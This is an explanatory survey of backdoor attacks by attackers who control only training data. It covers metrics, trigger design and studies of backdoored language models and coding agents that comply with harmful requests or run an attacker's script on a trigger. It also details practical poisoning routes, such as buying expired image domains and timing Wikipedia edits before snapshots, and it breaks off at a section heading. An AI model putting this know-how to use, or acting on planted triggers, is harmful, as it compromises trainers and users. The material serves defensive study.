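# Backdoor attacks on neural networks by an attacker who controls only the training data

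## What is a backdoor, and who controls what when a network is trained?

A backdoor in a neural network is a behaviour that an attacker plants during training and that appears only when the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. The network behaves normally on every other input, so an ordinary accuracy test does not reveal the backdoor. An attacker with access to the model can plant a backdoor in many ways, but one without that access can still try by supplying some of the training samples, even when an honest party runs the whole training process.

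*Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2017) gives the standard example, which involves face recognition. A company replaces its door badges with a camera and a face-recognition network. An in-house team gathers and labels the photographs of employees used to train the network. One member of the team adds a few dozen pictures of assorted people, all wearing the same model of reading glasses, and labels every picture with the name of an employee who is allowed into most rooms. After training, the network still recognises the staff, but it identifies anyone wearing those glasses as that employee. Other models of glasses have no effect.

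The word "backdoor" comes from software security, where it means malicious code that, for instance, accepts a secret password alongside the real ones. A reviewer can in principle find the malicious lines. Reading the code won't reveal the backdoor in the face-recognition network, because the trainer's code is clean and the backdoor is in the same learned numbers that the network uses to recognise the staff.

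### Training on a mixture of clean and poisoned samples

A classifier is a function $f_\theta$ that takes an input $x$, such as a photograph, and returns a score for each possible label. The label with the highest score is the prediction, $F_\theta(x)$. The parameters $\theta$ are the numbers, often many millions of them, that training adjusts. In supervised training, the trainer starts with samples, each pairing an input $x_i$ with the label $y_i$ it should receive. The trainer also chooses a loss $L$, a number that grows as the scores depart from the right label. Training is a search for parameters that minimize the total loss over all the samples.

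If an attacker made some of the samples, the sum has two parts. Let there be $N_b$ clean samples $(x_i, y_i)$ and $N_p$ poisoned ones $(\tilde{x}_j, \tilde{y}_j)$. Guo, Tondi and Barni (2021), in *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences*, write the objective as

$$\theta^{*}=\arg\min_{\theta}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{N_b} L\big(f_\theta(x_i),y_i\big)+\sum_{j=1}^{N_p} L\big(f_\theta(\tilde{x}_j),\tilde{y}_j\big)\right).$$

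The trainer's program runs through one dataset with one loss function, and each poisoned sample counts exactly as much as a clean one. Only a person who knows which samples are poisoned can separate the two sums. A data-only attacker decides what goes into the second sum but cannot change anything else in the formula, including the loss $L$, the form of $f$ and the method of minimisation.

### The measures

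An attack has a trigger and a target output. In a classifier, the target output is a class $t$, here the privileged employee. It is better to think of the trigger as an operation than as a picture, because the same pair of glasses produces a different input for each face and camera angle. $T(x)$ denotes the input $x$ with the attacker's trigger added.

The poisoning rate is the poisoned share of the whole training set,

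$$\alpha=\frac{N_p}{N_p+N_b},$$

and $N_p$ by itself is the poison count. Two further quantities describe the trained model. Clean accuracy is the share of $N_{\text{test}}$ ordinary test inputs, free of the trigger, that the model labels correctly:

$$\text{clean accuracy}=\frac{\#\{i: F_\theta(x_i)=y_i\}}{N_{\text{test}}}.$$

The attack success rate is the share of triggered test inputs that come out as the target class, leaving aside those that belong to the target class anyway:

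$$\text{attack success rate}=\frac{\#\{i: y_i\neq t \text{ and } F_\theta(T(x_i))=t\}}{\#\{i: y_i\neq t\}}.$$

Suppose a training set holds 50,000 images in ten classes, with 5,000 images under each label, and an attacker made 75 of them, all with the target label. The poisoning rate is 75/50,000, or 0.15%. Within the target class, the rate is 75/5,000, or 1.5%, which Guo and colleagues track separately as the class poisoning ratio. Some papers divide by the number of clean samples alone, including *CatBack* (2025), which covers attacks against tabular data. In this example, that gives 75/49,925, which still rounds to 0.15%. The two definitions differ noticeably only at high rates. With one poisoned sample for every nine clean ones, the rate is 10% under the first definition and 11.1% under the second.

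Suppose the test set has 10,000 images, 1,000 per class. The tester measures clean accuracy on all 10,000 without the trigger, then measures attack success by adding the trigger to the 9,000 images outside the target class. If the model classifies 8,550 of those as the target, the attack success rate is 95%. Excluding the 1,000 target-class images matters most when an attack has failed. For example, a model with no backdoor might classify 950 of the target-class images correctly and mistake 90 of the other 9,000 for the target class. Its attack success rate is 90/9,000, or 1%. Counting all 10,000 images would raise the rate to 10.4% and make a harmless model look slightly compromised.

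Not every paper states that the attack success rate excludes inputs whose true class is already the target. *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (Gao, Doan and colleagues, 2020) defines the rate over test samples bearing the trigger without mentioning their true class, whereas *Checkerboard* (2026), an attack paper, states its goal in terms of non-target inputs. Papers also differ in how confident a prediction must be to count. Chen and colleagues counted a prediction only if the model gave it a probability above 0.85, as a door-access system might. They also measured how often inputs bearing a wrong trigger, such as other glasses, were classified as the target. That rate should be zero, because a trigger is of little use as a secret key if any glasses can activate the backdoor.

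A user can measure a model's clean accuracy on a held-out test set, but measuring its attack success rate requires knowing the trigger. The attacker aims for the clean accuracy to match that of an honestly trained model. Guo and colleagues reflect this difference in access in their notation, which assigns the clean test set to the user and the triggered one to the attacker. The attack success rates in the literature come from researchers who planted the backdoors themselves.

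### Who controls what

Before training starts, the data collector gathers raw samples, and either the collector or someone else labels them. The trainer chooses the architecture, loss and training settings, runs the training and holds the finished parameters. The user deploys the model and may belong to a different organisation from the trainer.

Guo and colleagues classify attacks by how much control the attacker has over training. Under full control, the attacker trains the model, and an honest user can inspect the finished model and its inputs but not the training. Under partial control, the trainer is honest, but the attacker can interfere with the collection of samples and sometimes with their labels. The trainer can then provide an additional defence by removing suspicious samples from the dataset before training the model.

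Partial control means the attacker controls only the training data, and recent papers describe this case in similar terms. In *SCR* (2026), which concerns the detection of poisoned images, the attacker is a malicious contributor who can alter some of the contributed images, and their labels if the attack requires it, but has no control over the model or the training. The defender can read all the data and choose the architecture and training method, but does not know whether any poison is present, how much, what the trigger looks like or which class is the target. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) assumes a third-party dataset that the attacker can change freely before release. *SCR* also gives the trainer a small set of labelled images known to be clean, while the other paper allows no additional samples, so defences that need a clean set cannot be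 used in its setting.

The US standards institute NIST has published a vocabulary for such differences. Its report, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), lists six capabilities for attacks on predictive models, three of which describe the data-only attacker. "Training data control" is the power to insert or modify a subset of the training samples. "Label limit", though listed as a capability, is a restriction: the attacker cannot set the labels of the poisoned samples. It applies when the trainer or an outside service does the labelling, as when anti-virus software classifies files that strangers submit. "Testing data control" is the power to alter inputs once the model is in use. A backdoor attacker needs it because somebody has to present the trigger, which in the badge example means wearing glasses. Vassilev and colleagues observe that backdoor attacks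 are the only ones in the literature that require control of both training and testing data.

The other three capabilities are model control (changing the parameters), source code control, and query access (submitting inputs and reading the answers). The data-only attacker lacks the first two. For generative models the list is shorter and has no separate entry for testing data; anyone who can submit a prompt can include a trigger phrase. The definitions above must also be broadened somewhat for these models. A sample may be a document or a conversation, the target output is a kind of text rather than a class, and authors sometimes state the poisoning rate in tokens, the word fragments that language models process.

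### The data-only case among other routes to a backdoor

Gao and colleagues divide the ways of planting a backdoor into six attack surfaces. In one of them, tampering after deployment, the attacker changes the weights of a running model, for example by flipping bits in the computer's memory. This involves neither data nor training. The table compares the data-only case with the remaining four. It omits control of the testing data because the attacker has that in every row.

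| Attack surface | What the attacker controls | Control of training, after Guo and colleagues | Capabilities, after Vassilev and colleagues | Can an honest party inspect the poison? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data collection (data-only) | Some samples, sometimes their labels | Partial | Training data control, with or without label limit | Yes, the trainer |
| Outsourced training | Data, loss, settings and weights | Full | Training data, model and source code control | No, the user receives only the model |
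| Downloaded pretrained model | Everything up to release, but not the user's later fine-tuning | Full until release | Model control | No |
| Poisoned code | A library or loss function that others run | Outside their scheme | Source code control | Only by auditing the code |
| Federated learning | The data and model updates of some participants | Outside their scheme | Training data and model control, for those participants | No, the data stay with the participants |

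In federated learning, many participants train copies of a model on their own data and send only the updated parameters to a server, which merges them. Because the server never sees the data, this protects privacy but also hides a dishonest participant's samples from inspection. An attacker who poisons a library's code needs the least access, because they don't have to see the data or the model, but the attack could reach every project that uses the library.

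The data-only attacker is weaker than a malicious trainer, who can add a term to the loss that teaches the model to evade known defences. The data-only attacker must also give the victim the poisoned samples. Gao and colleagues point out that this is the only setting in which the defender is likely to get hold of such samples before the attack itself. They graded the typical attack success as "very high" for outsourcing and "medium" for data collection. However, the grades are from 2020, and the only attacks they class under data collection are ones whose labels look correct to a human. The "medium" grade is therefore weak evidence about an attacker who can also choose labels.

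The rows differ more in who the attacker is than in the technique used. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) considers three scenarios, including a poisoned dataset on a public repository and an outsourced training job, and assumes the same attack in all of them: put the trigger on some samples, relabel them and train in the standard way. Such an experiment is evidence about data-only attackers, even though a malicious trainer could have done the same, unless the attacker also adjusted the loss or the weights. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft study of coding agents, treats poisoned datasets and poisoned model checkpoints (saved copies of a model's parameters) as two supply-chain routes to outcomes such as remote code execution. The distinction matters to defenders because a trainer can search a dataset for bad samples, while a checkpoint arrives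 already trained.

### Backdoors and other kinds of poisoning

Data poisoning is older than neural-network backdoors, and most of it had the cruder aim of making a model useless by lowering its overall accuracy. This is called indiscriminate or availability poisoning. Vassilev and colleagues describe an early case from 2008, in which researchers trained a spam filter on spam stuffed with words common in legitimate mail, and the filter began to block legitimate messages. In the badge example, an indiscriminate attack would leave the camera unable to tell the staff apart. The company would notice within a day, and a routine accuracy test would probably have caught the problem earlier.

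Targeted poisoning targets one or a few test inputs that the attacker chose in advance. Gao and colleagues describe a version in which the attacker subtly alters pictures of fish so that their internal representations in the network lie close to that of a particular dog picture. People still label the altered pictures as fish, and after training, the network classifies the dog picture as a fish. The dog picture itself is unmodified, so the attacker needs neither a trigger nor control of the test data. The corresponding attack on the badge system would let in one particular person, with or without glasses, whereas a backdoor lets in anyone who carries the trigger, even on inputs the attacker had not seen when poisoning the data. However, a backdoor attacker must get the trigger into the test input as well as poison the training data, a requirement that *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks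 on Neural Networks* (2022) also uses to distinguish backdoors from other attacks.

Authors disagree on how to classify these attacks. *Machine Learning Security against Data Poisoning* (2022) separates indiscriminate, targeted and backdoor attacks, while *Securing AI Systems* (2025) counts backdoors as a special case of targeted poisoning. Gao and colleagues do the reverse and count the fish-and-dog attack as a backdoor, with the chosen picture as the trigger. One attack by Chen and colleagues is a borderline case. Its key is a single photograph of the attacker's own face, and the backdoor activates for slightly noisy versions of that photograph and little else. It makes sense to call an attack a backdoor when the attacker has a trigger that can be added to new inputs, a test that the glasses pass easily and the single photograph barely passes.

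Adversarial examples differ from backdoors in that they involve no poisoning. The attacker takes an honestly trained model and computes a change to the input that makes the model misclassify it. Earlier researchers had fooled face recognition this way with glasses, but they had to design a special pair for each wearer. With a backdoor, the attacker can pick an ordinary pair from a shop and poison the training data so that the model learns to treat the glasses as a trigger.

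### Where the threat model came from

The two founding papers, both from 2017, differ on which attacker is realistic. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) assumes a malicious trainer. The user sends the trainer a description of the network and the training data, gets back parameters, and accepts them if accuracy on a private validation set reaches a threshold. The trainer may add samples, alter the learning rate or write the parameters by hand. Gu and colleagues acknowledged that earlier work on poisoning let the attacker control only a share of the data, but they thought this assumption made sense mainly for models cheap enough to train at home. Deep learning was expensive, and people rented the computing power. Two days before a major conference deadline that year, the price of Amazon's 16-GPU machine hit its ceiling of $144 an hour. Even so, Gu and colleagues mainly attacked by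 adding mislabelled samples to the training set, which does not in itself require a malicious trainer.

Chen and colleagues took the opposite view and considered it implausible that an attacker would have access to the model. Their attacker can only add training samples, and knows neither the architecture nor the rest of the training data. They reported that about 50 added samples among some 600,000 were enough to make a trigger such as the glasses work. Gao and colleagues list this paper under outsourced training, which contradicts the paper's stated threat model.

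Each assumption about what the attacker controls fits some victims. A firm that rents a training service is exposed to the attack in *BadNets*, in which the trainer is malicious. A developer that trains a large language model on its own machines doesn't face that threat, but it depends on text from a vast number of outside sources. Vassilev and colleagues identify the scale and diversity of those sources as a large attack surface for poisoned data.

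## What does a backdoor attacker want from the trained model?

A data-only attacker cannot edit the trained model, so the poisoned samples have to produce everything the attacker wants from it. In a small example from *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026), the trainer teaches a language model to answer factual questions correctly even when the user suggests a wrong answer, such as Quito for the capital of Peru. In some of the training samples, the attacker puts the phrase "Quartz ledger:" before the question and changes the answer to agree with the user. After training, the model accepts the wrong suggestion on nearly every question that starts with the phrase. When the phrase is absent, it answers about 88% of questions correctly, as it would have without the poisoned samples.

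Besides these two results, many attackers want phrases similar to the trigger to have no effect, the poisoned samples to pass inspection, the trigger to reach the model intact, and the backdoor to keep working after later changes to the model.

### The goals and how researchers measure them

Chen and colleagues aimed for an attack success rate of more than 90%. A classifier either predicts the target class or does not, but generated text can partly match what the attacker wants. In *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models*, Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025) therefore score each output from 0 to 1 and average the scores over the triggered test inputs. If the attacker wants insults, a harmless reply scores 0 and an outright insult scores 1.

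Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, recommend assessing normal behaviour by reporting how much the attack changes clean accuracy. In the face-recognition experiments of Chen and colleagues, an honestly trained model scored 97.83%, and models with a glasses backdoor scored between 97.5% and 98.0%. Language models have no single accuracy, so researchers test several abilities. They also need to check that the target output does not appear without the trigger, which a benchmark score would not reveal. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, ran both kinds of test. Their largest poisoned models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks, against 58.3% for a clean model, and after post-training they never produced the attacker's command on a standard set of trigger-free requests.

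Near-trigger accuracy measures how precise the backdoor is. The tester adds a similar but wrong trigger, written here as $T'(x)$, and counts how often the model still behaves normally:

$$\text{near-trigger accuracy}=\frac{\#\{i:\text{the model behaves normally on }T'(x_i)\}}{N_{\text{test}}}.$$

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, used three Latin-sounding words as the trigger for models that otherwise refuse harmful requests. One model refused every harmful request without the trigger, complied with 96% when the trigger was present, and refused 93% when a near-trigger was used instead. Chen and colleagues' 0% success with the wrong glasses is equivalent to a near-trigger accuracy of 100%. That 100% is not directly comparable with the 93% here, because the score depends on how closely the tester's wrong triggers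 resemble the right one.

Near-trigger accuracy can also change during training. When Souly and colleagues gave a partly trained model five batches of poisoned text, this accuracy dropped somewhat, then returned to nearly 100% as training continued on clean text. The attack success rate slowly fell during the clean training. The model seems to have learned too broad a rule at first and then narrowed it.

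The attacker also wants the poisoned samples to look ordinary, because the trainer can inspect them. Guo and colleagues describe an image trigger that replaces the lowest of the eight bits in each pixel value, changing the value by at most 1 out of 255. At a poisoning rate of 4%, the attack succeeded 96.6% of the time on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. Another trigger warps the whole image slightly, as a small change of viewpoint would. For text, *Hidden Backdoors in Human-Centric Language Models* (2021) uses fluent machine-written sentences as triggers, since they differ subtly from human writing. At a poisoning rate of 3%, its attacks on a toxic-comment detector succeeded at least 97% of the time.

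No single number measures how ordinary a text looks. Fendley and colleagues propose averaging a naturalness score over the poisoned samples and separately counting how often a human would disagree with the labels. They also warn that authors use "stealthy" for several properties, including samples that are hard to detect, a low poisoning rate, correct labels and unchanged clean accuracy. An attack can have one of these properties without the others.

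A trigger in the physical world has to work despite changes in viewpoint, distance and lighting. Chen and colleagues photographed five people from five angles, in real sunglasses and in real reading glasses. To test the backdoor on one person, they poisoned the training set with the other four people's 20 photographs and up to 180 digitally edited ones. With the sunglasses, 40 poisoned samples were enough to make the backdoor work on every photograph of two of the people. For the other three, it still failed on some photographs after 200 samples. The reading glasses were harder to learn, but after 80 samples the backdoor worked from at least one angle for each person. Software can also damage a trigger before the model receives the image. Cropping can remove a mark in the corner, and JPEG compression alters the lowest bits of each pixel, so a trigger hidden in those bits suits an attacker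 who can deliver the file unchanged.

Finally, the attacker may need the backdoor to survive fine-tuning or pruning (removing parameters so that the model takes less compute to run). Fendley and colleagues write this persistence as $\text{ASR}(\delta(M))$, the attack success rate of the model $M$ after a modification $\delta$. A backdoor has a separate persistence score for each modification, and surviving one is weak evidence that it will survive another.

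### Which inputs lead to which outputs

Let $m(y)$ be the class that the attacker wants for a triggered input whose true class is $y$. In an all-to-one attack, $m(y)=t$ for every class, so anyone wearing the glasses is classified as the privileged employee. In a one-to-one attack, the attacker needs $m(s)=t$ only for a single source class $s$. In an all-to-all attack, each class has its own target. A digit classifier might classify every marked digit as the next one up. *Revealing Perceptible Backdoors, without the Training Set* (2019) points out that an all-to-all attack on $K$ classes amounts to $K$ one-to-one attacks that share a trigger.

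The trigger can limit the attacker's choice of source classes. An attacker with an invisible trigger can pick any source class, but a visible trigger has to suit the images that carry it. Sunglasses, for example, would look odd on a lorry but natural on a face. The poisoning method can also limit the choice. According to *Narcissus* (2022), two earlier correct-label attacks work only one-to-one because their algorithms need a chosen pair of classes. Defenders cannot rely on such limits, and *Revealing Perceptible Backdoors* advises them to assume nothing about the number of source classes.

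The trigger may also vary. If the same odd word, such as "tq", appears in every poisoned sample, a defender who notices it can find all of those samples by searching for it. *Backdoor Attacks with Input-unique Triggers in NLP* (2023) avoids this by using a different generated sentence as the trigger for each input. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites an attack whose trigger is several short strings scattered over a conversation. In *The Model Plants the Trigger* (2026), the trigger is a word that the model writes in an earlier answer.

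### Target outputs in language models

Gibberish is the simplest target output researchers have studied. It makes the model useless for any text that contains the trigger. Souly and colleagues measured it by perplexity, which is higher when text is less predictable, and counted an increase of more than 50 as a success. They also studied a switch from English to German, which is harmless, easy to check, and does not depend on how capable the model is.

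Making the model comply with harmful requests is a more serious goal, and it is harder to measure. A model that has only been pretrained will continue harmful text even without a backdoor, so a tester can detect this backdoor only after the trainer has taught the model to refuse.

Other attackers want the model to spread a biased claim. Fendley and colleagues describe a "virtual prompt" attack, in which the triggered model responds as if it had received a hidden instruction such as "describe Joe Biden negatively". They also cite an experiment in which 100 to 500 politically slanted responses biased a model even on topics those responses didn't cover.

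When the model is an agent, the target output can be an action. Hu and colleagues trained agents that write commands for a computer to run. When the trigger appears, these agents write a command that downloads a script from the attacker's address and executes it. The attacker can replace the script at any time, so a single memorised command can deliver new attacks long after training has ended. The command itself is a fixed string, and Hu and colleagues did not test whether poisoned data can teach an agent behaviour that adapts to its surroundings, such as adding a different security flaw to each program it edits.

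### How the goals conflict

A fainter trigger is harder for a person to see and often harder for the model to learn. Chen and colleagues blended glasses into the training photographs at 20% opacity, then tested the backdoor with the glasses at full strength. With 57 poisoned samples, large black-framed glasses worked only 7.25% of the time, while large purple sunglasses, which cover more of the face, worked more than 90% of the time. With 577 samples, every pair they tried worked more than 90% of the time. The attacker can make up for a faint trigger by adding more samples, but this makes the trainer more likely to notice the poisoning.

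A stronger trigger in the training data can make a backdoor work less often on images with a weaker trigger. In another experiment, Chen and colleagues blended random noise over whole images. With 577 poisoned training samples at 10% opacity, the backdoor worked on 28.0% of test images that carried the noise at 10%. When they raised the training opacity to 20%, success on those test images fell to 6.8%, perhaps because the model had learned to respond to the stronger pattern. A trigger's visibility to people also depends on its pattern as well as its opacity. At 20%, a Hello Kitty cartoon showed up like a watermark, but the noise was still hard to notice.

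Using fewer poisoned samples makes the attack harder to discover and preserves clean accuracy, but weakens the backdoor. *Label Poisoning is All You Need* (2023) shows this on CIFAR-10 with an attack that changes only labels. With 150 changed labels, the model classified 12.4% of triggered lorry images as the target class, and clean accuracy was 92.3%. With 1,500, success rose to 99.8% and clean accuracy fell to 89.9%. Attackers face a similar trade-off when they keep the labels of poisoned samples correct. *Strategic Sample Selection for Improved Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in Text Classification* (Kirci and Gursoy, 2025) notes that these samples pass inspection more easily, but that researchers generally consider the attack more difficult. *Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* (2024) adds that it needs a higher poisoning rate and still succeeds less often.

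A trigger that is too common activates the backdoor by accident. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) tested word triggers on 5,000 ordinary requests. One-word triggers misfired on 0.8% to 1.2% of them, depending on the model, and two-word triggers on 0.2% to 0.3%. At 1%, an assistant that handles a million requests a day would misbehave 10,000 times daily, and somebody would probably notice. Longer triggers also worked slightly more reliably, so their only disadvantage is that the attacker has to get more words into the input. The trigger in *The Model Plants the Trigger* is harder to choose, because it has to be a word that is rare in ordinary conversation but that the model uses naturally when the attacker steers the topic. The paper settled on "dormant" after counting word frequencies in three collections of conversations.

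Hu and colleagues deliberately chose a broad trigger, any file path containing the word "anthropic". In their largest model, it worked almost equally well on paths from the poisoned documents (92.2%) and on new ones (92.0%). A victim whose computer has such paths supplies the trigger, so the attacker does not need access to the input. But the attacker cannot control when the backdoor activates or who sees it happen.

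### What a success rate counts

The figures of about 92% are Pass@32 rates, the share of prompts for which the agent writes the malicious command in at least one of 32 attempts. Hu and colleagues also report Pass@1, the share of individual attempts that succeed. They compared a file-path trigger with a rare string of unusual punctuation, which the attacker has to insert into something the agent reads. The table gives averages over three training runs. In each run, 0.1% of the pretraining text was poisoned, and the model was tested after all later training was complete.

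| Trigger | Model size (parameters) | Success per attempt | Success within 32 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| File path | 4 billion | 50.9% | 92.7% |
| File path | 1.7 billion | 10.9% | 51.9% |
| File path | 0.6 billion | 0.7% | 13.1% |
| Rare string | 4 billion | 1.8% | 10.5% |
| Rare string | 1.7 billion | 0.4% | 4.0% |
| Rare string | 0.6 billion | 0.1% | 2.1% |

If every attempt had the same chance $p$ of success, the chance of at least one success in 32 attempts would be $1-(1-p)^{32}$. In one run with the rare string and the largest model, 3.96% of attempts succeeded, so the formula would give 73%. The actual figure was 20.0%, because the successes were concentrated in certain prompts. The trigger worked about one time in five on those prompts and never on the other 80%.

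Hu and colleagues chose 32 attempts because a deployed agent encounters the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. But they repeated the same prompt, whereas real users send different ones. For an attacker who reaches 32 different prompts from the same set, 73% is the better estimate of the chance of at least one success. For a single try, it is about 4%. Repeated attempts also raise the false-alarm rate. On versions of the rare-string tasks without the trigger, the models produced the command in at most 0.06% of attempts, but they produced it at least once in 32 attempts on up to 1.0% of prompts.

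The choice of source classes matters just as much for image classifiers. In *Label Poisoning is All You Need*, changing 300 labels gave 54.9% success when the attacker wanted only lorries classified as the target class, and 28.0% when the attacker wanted this for every class. With 500 labels, the figures were 87.2% and 58.1%. These are different attacks, each scored on its own goal, but scoring the same attack in different ways can make an even larger difference. For example, if a ten-class model's backdoor works on 95% of triggered lorries and 1% of triggered images from each of the other eight non-target classes, its success rate is 95% when the tester counts only lorries and about 11% when the tester counts all nine classes equally.

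## How do poisoned samples get into a training set?

Most research on poisoning starts from a dataset that already contains the attacker's samples. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) noted in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* that hundreds of papers had studied what such samples do and how to hide them, but not how an attacker would get them into the dataset.

Some attackers collect or handle data for the trainer and can add poisoned samples themselves. Others contribute samples to a dataset that many people build together, or post them on the web, where a crawler (a program that downloads pages automatically) may find them. A collector can be nearly certain that the trainer will use the poisoned samples, while someone who posts them on the web has to estimate the chance.

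### Data collectors and contributors

The team member in the badge example can put poisoned samples straight into the training set. The maintainer of a large public dataset can do the same, and could also send different versions to different users. Carlini and colleagues propose defences that assume the maintainer is honest. As a longer-term measure, they suggest a public log of each dataset's contents, so that users can check that they all received the same data. A maintainer could still give everyone the same poisoned data, but outsiders would have a fixed record to examine.

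Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, count insiders among the main threats to advanced AI models, alongside hostile states. They also imagine an attack in which spies poison a company's training data without editing the dataset itself. The spies steal the passwords of engineers at an AI company, work out how the company filters its training data, and then fill public code repositories with poisoned samples that will pass the filters.

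An attacker who contributes samples to a dataset has less control than one who collects it. *Mithridates* (Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, 2023) considers datasets built from social media posts or from the work of many paid or volunteer contributors. Moderators remove some of the poisoned samples, and the data collector may limit how many samples it takes from each person. The attacker can open more accounts, but has to maintain them and avoid detection by moderators, so the effort rises roughly in proportion to the number of poisoned samples. With a limit of five samples per account, for example, an attacker needs 15 accounts to contribute 75 poisoned images.

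### Images that change after a dataset is indexed

Maintainers of the largest image datasets publish a list of web addresses, with a caption for each image, instead of the images themselves because of storage costs, privacy and copyright. Each trainer downloads the images separately, and an image may have changed since the maintainer indexed it. Carlini and colleagues call an attack that exploits this "split-view poisoning", because the maintainer and the trainer see different content at the same address.

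The simplest way to change the images is to buy the domain that hosts them. When a domain's owner stops paying the regular fee, anyone can buy it and serve any picture from the old addresses. Carlini and colleagues checked ten datasets in 2022 and reported that $1,000 would buy control of between 0.02% and 0.79% of the images, depending on the dataset. A table in the same paper, based on 2023 figures, lists somewhat lower minimums, from 0.01% to 0.61%. For LAION-400M and COYO-700M, $60 a year was enough to control 0.01% of the images, or roughly 40,000 and 75,000 images respectively.

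Older datasets contain more expired domains, but new ones have them too. Carlini and colleagues checked COYO-700M on the day of its release and found that an attacker could already control 0.1% of its images by buying expired domains for less than $1,000. The maintainers had taken nearly a year to collect the dataset, and some domains had expired in the meantime.

The attack affects only people who download the images after the attacker buys the domains. Carlini and colleagues measured how many people still did so by buying six expired domains from each dataset and logging the requests, without serving any images. Over six months, they counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned.

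The buyer of a domain cannot edit the captions in the index, but can choose domains whose images already have useful captions. Carlini and colleagues tested this on their own copy of LAION-400M. They picked ten labels, such as "apple", and for each label found 1,000 images that had the word in their captions and were hosted on cheap domains. They replaced all 1,000 with a single unrelated picture and trained a model that matches images to text. The model gave the picture the chosen label in 60% of cases, although each set of 1,000 images made up only 0.00025% of the dataset.

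This experiment was targeted poisoning without a trigger. To plant a backdoor, an attacker could use the same domains to serve many different pictures that all contain a trigger. The existing captions would then act as the wrong labels. Carlini and colleagues did not test this version.

### Edits timed to precede a snapshot

Anyone can edit Wikipedia, but other editors usually undo vandalism within minutes. A poisoned edit can still reach a training set, because trainers use snapshots rather than the live site. If the snapshot program copies an article while the bad edit is there, the edit stays in that snapshot permanently. Carlini and colleagues call this "frontrunning", since the attacker gets the edit into the snapshot before moderators can undo it.

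The attacker needs to know when the program will copy a given article. English Wikipedia's snapshots start on the 1st and 20th of each month and take nearly a day. The program works through the articles in a fixed order and at a steady speed, so the delay between the start of the snapshot and the copying of article $i$ is about the same each time. If the current snapshot starts at $t_0$, the attacker can predict the copying time as

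$$\hat{t}_i = t_0 + (\hat{t}_{i,\text{prev}} - t_{0,\text{prev}}),$$

where $t_{0,\text{prev}}$ is the start of the previous snapshot and $\hat{t}_{i,\text{prev}}$ is the estimated time at which the program copied the article then. Wikipedia does not publish the copying times, but an attacker can infer them by checking which edits made it into the previous snapshot. Most of the predictions were within about 30 minutes of the best later estimate.

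An edit that comes too late misses the snapshot, while one that comes too early gives the moderators time to undo it. Suppose the attacker makes each edit at $\hat{t}_i + a$, where $a$ is an adjustment that is the same for all articles. Carlini and colleagues estimated the share of edits that would reach the snapshot as

$$\mathcal{A}(a)=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{i\in D}\big(1-p_{\text{rev}}(\hat{t}_i+a;\,t_i^{\text{high}})\big)\cdot \mathbb{1}[\hat{t}_i+a\le t_i^{\text{low}}].$$

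Here $D$ is the set of articles, and $t_i^{\text{low}}$ and $t_i^{\text{high}}$ are the earliest and latest times the program could have copied article $i$. The last factor is 1 if the edit is made before $t_i^{\text{low}}$ and 0 otherwise, and $p_{\text{rev}}$ is the chance that someone reverts the edit before $t_i^{\text{high}}$. Using the earliest time in one factor and the latest in the other makes the estimate conservative.

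With the best choice of $a$, an attacker could poison an estimated 6.5% of articles. For the other languages studied, the estimate ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%. Carlini and colleagues calculated these estimates from 18 months of Wikipedia's records, without making any edits. They expect limits on editing speed and account bans to keep a real attacker well below these figures.

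### Hashes, delayed snapshots and their costs

To prevent split-view poisoning, a maintainer can publish a cryptographic hash of each image, which is a short code computed from the file. Any change to the file changes the code. The trainer's download program recomputes the code and discards any image whose code does not match the published one. Carlini and colleagues reported that the maintainers of six of the ten datasets, including LAION-400M, had added hashes after hearing about the attack. The researchers also added an option for checking hashes to img2dataset, the download program behind about three quarters of the requests to their domains.

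Hash checks reject many harmless images, because website owners often resize or re-encode them. Of the 3.3 million images in the CC3M dataset, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. A trainer who required a match would lose about two thirds of the dataset. LAION-400M's maintainers made the hashes optional for this reason. A perceptual hash, which tolerates small changes to an image, would keep more of the data, but an attacker can design a poisoned image to match it.

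Hashes also don't protect a trainer whose software doesn't check them. Two older face datasets already had hashes, but Carlini and colleagues found only one script that checked them among the six most popular download scripts for each. Three large datasets released after the first version of their paper, including Falcon RefinedWeb, had no hashes for their images.

Carlini and colleagues proposed copying Wikipedia's articles into each snapshot in random order. Moderators took 2.5 hours on average to catch vandalism, so if the copying were spread randomly over 24 hours, about 90% of articles would be safe from a malicious edit made at a random time. This assumes that the attacker doesn't keep restoring the edit from new accounts. Another option is to hold each snapshot for a day and apply trusted moderators' corrections before releasing it. By the paper's figures, of the bad edits that moderators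 eventually catch, they undo 50% within five minutes and 90% within a day. Researchers at Wikimedia, the organisation behind Wikipedia, acknowledged the vulnerability, but the paper reports no change to the snapshots.

Governments have since taken up some of this advice. In May 2025 the US National Security Agency and its partners published *AI Data Security*, which gives guidance on protecting training data. According to BABL AI's *NSA, CISA, and Allies Release Joint Guidance on Securing Data for AI*, the guidance warns that poisoning a web-scale dataset can cost as little as $60, and recommends checking hashes and having curators download their data again regularly. It also calls for dataset providers to certify that their data are free from compromise, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine notes in *NSA Issues Cybersecurity Guidance and Best Practices for AI Systems* (2025).

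Researchers have found the same weakness in PDFs. *What Users See Is Not What Models Read* (2026) describes files that show a reader one text and give another to the software that extracts text for language models. Checking a file's hash cannot detect this, because the file never changes. It also doesn't help if the attacker's content was already on a web page when the page was first indexed.

### From a web comment to a training document

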